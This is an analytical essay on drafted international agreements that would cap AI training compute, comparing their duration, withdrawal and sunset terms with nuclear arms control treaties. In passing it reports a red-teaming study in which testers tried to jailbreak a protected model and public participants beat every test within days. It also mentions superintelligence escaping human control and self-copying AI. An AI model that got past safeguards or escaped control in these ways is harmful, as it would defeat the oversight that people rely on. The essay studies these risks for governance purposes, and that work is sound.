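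Negotiators have since returned to fixed dates. In June, Latin Times' *U.S. and Iran Reportedly Weigh Memorandum That Would Freeze Enrichment* (2026) described a framework under which Iran would stop enriching uranium for 15 to 20 years and dismantle its facilities. That month's interim deal instead left the nuclear programme to two months of further talks, according to Arab News' *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran's nuclear program* (2026). In November, Iran was still refusing to send its enriched uranium abroad under any agreement, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

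## What drafters of AI agreements have taken from this record

Researchers have drafted several agreements to limit how far companies and governments may develop AI, and they have drawn opposite lessons from the arms control record. One draft has no end date and imposes serious consequences on states that leave. Another would last five years and let a state leave with four months' notice.

Developers train an AI model by running vast numbers of calculations on specialized chips. Both drafts rely on a cap on the number of calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), that may go into one model.

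### No end date and a costly exit

The first design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization. MIRI expects that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably be catastrophic if built with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor those above 10²², and restrict research that makes general AI systems more capable. Some models released in 2025 had already passed the upper limit.

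Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration. A party may leave under the usual supreme interests clause, with 12 months' notice. During that time, it must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI after it leaves. It must hand over or disable its equipment for making advanced chips, along with every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. If credible evidence later shows that it is trying to build superintelligence, the remaining parties may take "Protective Actions" against it. These range from sanctions to cyber operations and, as a last resort, military strikes.

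The agreement's main prohibition would therefore still bind a state that withdrew. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond the withdrawal provisions they found in earlier treaties. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the European Union's 2005 proposal to keep a departing state's civil plants under inspection, which the NPT's parties did not adopt. The MIRI team had North Korea in mind, since sanctions did not stop its weapons programme after it announced its withdrawal. They also suggest stronger barriers to withdrawal, such as switches that would let China and the United States permanently shut down each other's chips.

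These terms discourage withdrawal, but they may also encourage the secret cheating that Helfer thought exit clauses could prevent. Under Article XV, a government that gave notice would have to surrender its hardware, while one that cheated would keep it until it was caught. Scher and colleagues rely on inspections, whistleblowers and national intelligence services to catch cheats. Article XV also has no provision for a government that announces it is suspending its participation, as Russia did with New START.

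### Does the MIRI draft have an exit plan?

Unlimited duration does not mean that the drafters want the halt to be permanent. They expect it to last as long as necessary, possibly for decades. In their commentary they suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- a field of safety research with a record of success over years;
- a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence;
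- strong controls on misuse and proliferation;
- a single, globally monitored development project.

None of these conditions appears in the agreement itself, which instead sets out a procedure for revising its terms. A technical body could change the training thresholds unless the Executive Council vetoed the change, and larger revisions would need the Council's consensus. The Council would at first consist of only the United States and China. Review conferences would meet every three years.

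Some critics who want slower, supervised development say that this is not an exit plan. They would let developers build the most capable systems that humans can confidently control, and then use those systems for safety research. They argue that restricting research delays the knowledge needed to end the halt, and that an arrangement meant to last for decades may well collapse before that knowledge arrives. Defenders of the draft reply that the governing body can decide whether to end the halt once developers produce credible evidence of safety, and that officials will know more then than anyone writing a test today.

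*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier MIRI version from If Anyone Builds It with the same duration and withdrawal terms, gives another reason. It says that agreeing on how AI development should eventually continue would be "an extra difficult step", and that governments could agree to stop the race without it.

The critics are partly right. The draft says who can end the halt but sets no standard or deadline for the decision. Either China or the United States could keep the limits in place by withholding consent, much as any permanent member of the Security Council could prolong the sanctions on Iran before 2015. But the state withholding consent would be bound by the same limits, so it would lose something by prolonging them. Other parties could recommend amendments but not vote on them.

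An older draft, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), states a condition for lifting its cap. It also sets the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP and includes a supreme interests clause with six months' notice. The draft has no duration clause, so the treaty would continue until its parties ended it. A future international agency could lift the cap if it acquired "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. The text does not define such evidence, and the agency would be judging its own ability. Another article bans human-level AI, and the agency's power covers only the computing thresholds, so lifting the cap would apparently leave that ban in force.

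### Five years to write the conditions

Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) focuses on how limits on the most capable AI should end. It assumes that China and the NATO countries agree to cap the computing power used in training, while some weaker states do not join. The parties could relax the agreement by raising the cap in steps.

Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization would draft the conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would then have to accept them. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more or end it. A party could withdraw because of extraordinary events at four months' notice.

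Finke's model is the protection of the ozone layer. In 1985 governments signed a convention that committed them mainly to research, and two years later they added binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses the order, setting binding limits first and the conditions for lifting them later.

Finke does not say what would happen if the parties agreed on neither the conditions nor an extension. The cap would presumably lapse after its five-year term, which would give a strong bargaining position to whichever government most wanted to end it. NATO has 32 members, so 33 governments would have to agree, whereas the NPT's parties needed only a majority in 1995. Finke suggests that the agreement of a chosen group of signatories could be enough if unanimity seems too unlikely.

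Finke compared seven ways of relaxing or ending the limits against four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** whether the condition shows that the risks have really fallen, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it.
- **Verifiability:** whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** whether states keep a plausible way out if their views change.
- **Precedent:** whether similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

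| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No harmful incidents involving AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| One worldwide project to develop AI | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No condition for relaxing the limits | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
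| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Leaving the conditions to a later decision | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Preparedness covers both technical safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. Finke considers accuracy the most important criterion, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

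The ratings are one researcher's judgements, and they are not entirely consistent. Finke rates the precedent for having no condition as low in the discussion but medium in the table. Still, the ratings help explain the recommendation. If high counts as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1, and the four criteria have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order, progress in preparedness scores 23, the absence of incidents 21, and a fixed time limit only 19, because a date is not evidence of safety. Finke therefore uses the date to allow time to write a better condition, which leaves the hardest part of the agreement for later.

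One of Finke's examples shows how hard it is to know when to relax a limit. In 2025, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic paid testers to try to make a protected AI model produce harmful answers. After 3,000 hours, no tester had succeeded on all ten test cases. When the company opened a challenge to the public, several people beat every test in it within five days. A treaty body that had relaxed a limit after the first result would have acted too early.

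### Checking Finke's precedents

Finke's appendix on the exit terms of earlier agreements contains some errors. It gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but Article X.1 requires three. It says Japan ended the Washington Naval Treaty after 24 years, but Japan gave notice less than 13 years after signing. It also says New START was extended a month before it would have expired, but the two governments had only two days left. Finke bases the recommended notice period on construction times, so these errors do not affect it.

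Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside state could catch up, partly because of the "relative success" of the Washington Naval Treaty. But that treaty had an exit clause, and Japan used it, so it is not a precedent for omitting one.

Finke also suggests that the Vienna Convention's rule on a fundamental change of circumstances could justify leaving a treaty if an outside competitor emerges. But the rule covers only changes the parties did not foresee, and negotiators who had discussed this danger could hardly call it unforeseen.

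The survey also omits the 2015 Iran deal, the closest precedent for linking the end of limits to a finding by inspectors. Like that deal, Finke's proposal combines a date with a condition, and it has the same weakness that if the date arrives first, the limits end even though the condition has not been met.

### Would an end date bring in reluctant states?

Anyone who argues from the NPT to a fixed term for an AI agreement has to make five assumptions:

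1. An end date persuades reluctant states to join.
2. The parties learn what they need to know during the term.
3. Renewal is easier once the agreement works.
4. States can tolerate waiting out a notice period.
5. Expiry restores roughly the balance that existed before.

The NPT's 25-year term supports the first assumption, since it was a concession to states that objected to a permanent treaty. Governments may have even more reason for caution with AI, where Finke expects their views of the risks and benefits to change faster than in most other fields. A government unsure about the danger might accept five years of limits more readily than permanent ones.

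An end date could also reassure a rival that the limits will not lock in its disadvantage. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. According to one of them, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it feared permanent American dominance. Finke puts American AI models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so some officials in Beijing might see a permanent cap the same way. A cap low enough to erase that lead could instead make Washington reluctant, and Scher and colleagues accept that their draft gives up the lead.

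The case for an end date is weaker if the agreement depends on two countries. If either China or the United States withdrew, the other would have little reason to stay, so the withdrawal clause already protects both from a bad agreement. A short term could even deter a cautious government from joining, because it might fear that its rival would spend the five years preparing to race ahead.

Scher and colleagues expect governments to sign only once convinced of the danger. Signatories would then offer others access to AI chips for joining and put pressure on those that refused. A government that believes superintelligence could kill everyone has no obvious reason to want the ban to end on a set date. An end date would therefore help most to persuade governments that are worried but unconvinced.

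### Learning under a cap

During a fixed term, the parties would learn whether inspectors can locate chips, whether companies comply, and how the limits affect safety research. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could also test models trained within the limits and use the results to revise the thresholds.

They would learn much less about systems above the cap, because nobody would be allowed to build them. Five years without a disaster could mean that the limits had prevented one or that none would have happened anyway. This is a more serious form of Koremenos's problem of noise. Finke makes a similar point about using the absence of incidents as a condition, since safety under restrictions is poor evidence of safety without them.

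Outsiders already struggle to get the evidence they need. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A treaty body might have stronger legal rights than METR, but it would include representatives of rival states, so companies and governments would have even more reason to withhold evidence.

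Critics of the MIRI draft add that safety researchers learn more from experiments on more capable models. If so, a strict cap would slow the research that is supposed to justify lifting it. But the experiments could cause the disaster the agreement was meant to prevent if the critics are wrong about which systems humans can control. The parties can be fairly confident that they will learn how the agreement works, but not that they will learn when it is safe to end it.

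### Renewing limits that work

By the end of a successful term, inspectors would know their job, companies would have adapted to the rules, and governments would have seen whether their rivals kept their promises. The NPT's extension in 1995 and New START's in 2021 show that parties can prolong arms limits after gaining such experience.

Both extensions also depended on favourable rules the parties had agreed in advance, whereas Finke's parties would have to accept conditions written after they signed. New START's expiry is also discouraging because its ceilings still seemed to be working.

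Finke warns that companies and others with money at stake would concentrate their lobbying around a renewal date. How much governments must give up to comply could matter even more. They kept observing expired missile limits while those limits required little change in their plans, but an AI cap might become more expensive every year if governments believed they were giving up growing economic gains.

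Governments could also give up less under the cap over time, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. Models trained under the cap would become more useful, so governments would have less reason to abandon it. But the cap would also give less protection, which would weaken the case for renewal. A good record would help with renewal, but the voting rule and how much governments give up under the limits would probably matter more.

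### Notice periods and construction times

Six months' notice was bearable in arms control partly because rivals needed years to develop new missiles, but AI develops faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's finding that the length of task AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with answers that evaluators can check.

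At that rate, task length would grow by a factor of about 2.2 during Finke's four-month notice period and about 10 during MIRI's 12-month period. An agreement would presumably slow progress among its members, but not necessarily among states outside it.

ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data behind these figures and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every alternative assumption tested. The task lengths were much less certain, and one kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Progress seems slower on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress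 on several measures since 2024 but cautions that the speed-up may be concentrated in programming and mathematics.

Finke derived the four-month notice period from construction times instead. In the scenario, a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit and begins building a data centre. The signatories need to be free of the cap by the time the data centre opens. Finke cites data from the research group Epoch AI showing that the fastest completed frontier data centre took about four months to build, and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one would take 12 months. Finke chose the shorter figure, which falls at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied, so about seven in ten of those agreements require longer notice.

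This calculation gives a notice period that protects signatories from an outsider. Notice also has to protect the remaining parties from a state that leaves, which can require a different length. On the left of the table, a signatory gives notice on the day an outsider starts building. On the right, a party that has a data centre ready gives notice, and another party starts building one the same day.

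| Notice period | Signatory still bound after the outsider finishes: 4-month build | Same: 12-month build | Leaver's head start over the other party: 4-month build | Same: 12-month build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 months | 0 months | 1 month | 9 months |
| 4 months | 0 months | 0 months | 0 months | 8 months |
| 6 months | 2 months | 0 months | 0 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | 8 months | 0 months | 0 months | 0 months |

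In this simple model, the best notice period equals the construction time. If construction takes four months, Finke's four-month period removes both dangers, while MIRI's twelve-month period leaves signatories bound for eight months after the outsider is ready. If construction takes a year, MIRI's period removes both dangers, while Finke's gives a departing state an eight-month head start. Drafters cannot know years ahead how long construction will take, and Finke notes that the time could change.

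The model also assumes that governments notice construction immediately. If signatories discovered a four-month project after three months, four months' notice would keep them under the cap for three months after the outsider had finished. The leading AI countries also already have large data centres, which they could switch from running existing models to training new ones as soon as their notice ended. Construction time would therefore be a poor guide to how quickly they could act.

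The MIRI draft deals with this second problem by requiring the departing state to give up its chips during the notice period. Twelve months would be safe for the others if it complied, but a government that thought its supreme interests were in danger would have little reason to. The United States suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty before its notice period ended, even though it had far less to give up. For outsiders, the draft relies on export controls and, if those fail, Protective Actions.

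Waiting out a notice period is therefore tolerable only if the period matches how fast rivals can move, or if inspectors can disarm the withdrawing state before the period ends.

### What expiry would leave behind

When the limits on American and Soviet missile launchers expired in 1977, each country still had roughly the forces it had the day before and could answer new weapons by building more of its own. An AI cap might seem similar, since it would leave data centres and expertise in place, and the countries that led at the start might well lead at the end.

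However, a cap on computing power does not stop other kinds of progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years under a cap, the requirement would fall by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP at the end could do what would have taken about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the beginning. After seven years, the longest term Finke proposes, the factor would be 2,187.

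Chip factories would presumably keep producing chips too, so the parties would leave the agreement with better methods and more hardware than they had when they signed. Finke adds that developers who expected no renewal could prepare for a surge in training after the end date. The MIRI draft restricts research into more efficient methods largely to prevent this kind of hidden progress.

The gains might also be uneven. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved as much computing power as about two years of ordinary progress. A state that made a similar discovery during the term could keep it secret and use it as soon as the cap lapsed.

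If AI systems increasingly improve their successors, a lead could grow instead of shrinking, and a head start of a few months could be worth much more than it would be in building missiles. Newsroom America describes METR's Anthropic study as claiming that AI may be doubling the speed of AI progress at the company. And if a state built a superintelligence that escaped human control, states could not return to the earlier balance.

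This is the weakest of the five assumptions. Supporters of a fixed term could reply that their goal is better safety methods by the end date, not the earlier balance. But then the end date is safe only if the research succeeds on time, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can promise this. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

### Is nuclear arms control the right comparison?

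Some researchers doubt that nuclear treaties can teach much about AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) repeats three differences from an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Private companies lead the development of AI, while governments led that of nuclear weapons. AI is digital, but nuclear weapons require large physical facilities. AI also changes so quickly that the technology may be different by the time negotiators finish.

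Hatz's review adds that AI has uses throughout the economy and that no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. It also notes that people can copy a trained model, a risk with no direct nuclear parallel. Copying is a problem for MIRI's exit terms because inspectors could remove a departing state's chips but would find it much harder to prove that nobody had kept a copy of a powerful model.

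Hatz nevertheless defends the comparison, because researchers can take concepts for analysing rivalry from nuclear history, learn which approaches fail, and use it to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be alike. Fujimoto and Benz also keep using nuclear precedents, mainly because the stakes are comparable and no other field has such a long record of hostile powers learning to verify each other's promises.

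The NPT's 25-year initial term and the ABM Treaty's six-month notice period reflected the politics and technology of their time, so drafters of AI agreements have little reason to copy them. The procedural questions carry over much better. An AI agreement also needs a rule for what happens if the parties decide nothing, and its drafters have to settle whether a second extension is possible and who certifies that a condition has been met.

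### Limits meant to be permanent

Some people think AI should never be developed beyond a certain level, a view Finke attributes to Anthony Aguirre, who argued for it in 2023. An agreement based on this view would need no procedure for relaxing its limits. It would go further than the MIRI draft, which has no end date but anticipates the eventual development of safe superintelligence.

The case for permanence is strongest if the harm would be irreversible and no test could reliably show that a system was safe. Any end date or condition would then create an opportunity for a fatal mistake. The main objection is that a permanent ban would give up the benefits of advanced AI even if researchers later learned to build it safely. Permanence could also keep governments from signing. The parties could still end such an agreement by unanimous consent, but a single government could prevent that.

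A permanent cap on computing power would be especially hard to maintain. If the computing power needed to train an equally capable model kept falling by a factor of three each year, the parties would have to keep lowering the cap to get the same protection. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they consider monitoring those computers morally undesirable.

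Finke suggests that a ban on particular capabilities might not need to be relaxed. For instance, governments could prohibit AI systems that can copy themselves without human help, regardless of how much computing power went into them. But nobody has yet defined such capabilities in a way that developers could not evade.

Drafters could combine the two approaches, with a permanent ban on the most dangerous capabilities and a temporary cap on computing power. The Iran deal also combined permanent and temporary commitments, and its critics' main objection would apply here too. If the cap expired before inspectors could reliably detect the banned capabilities, a government could break the ban too quickly for others to respond.
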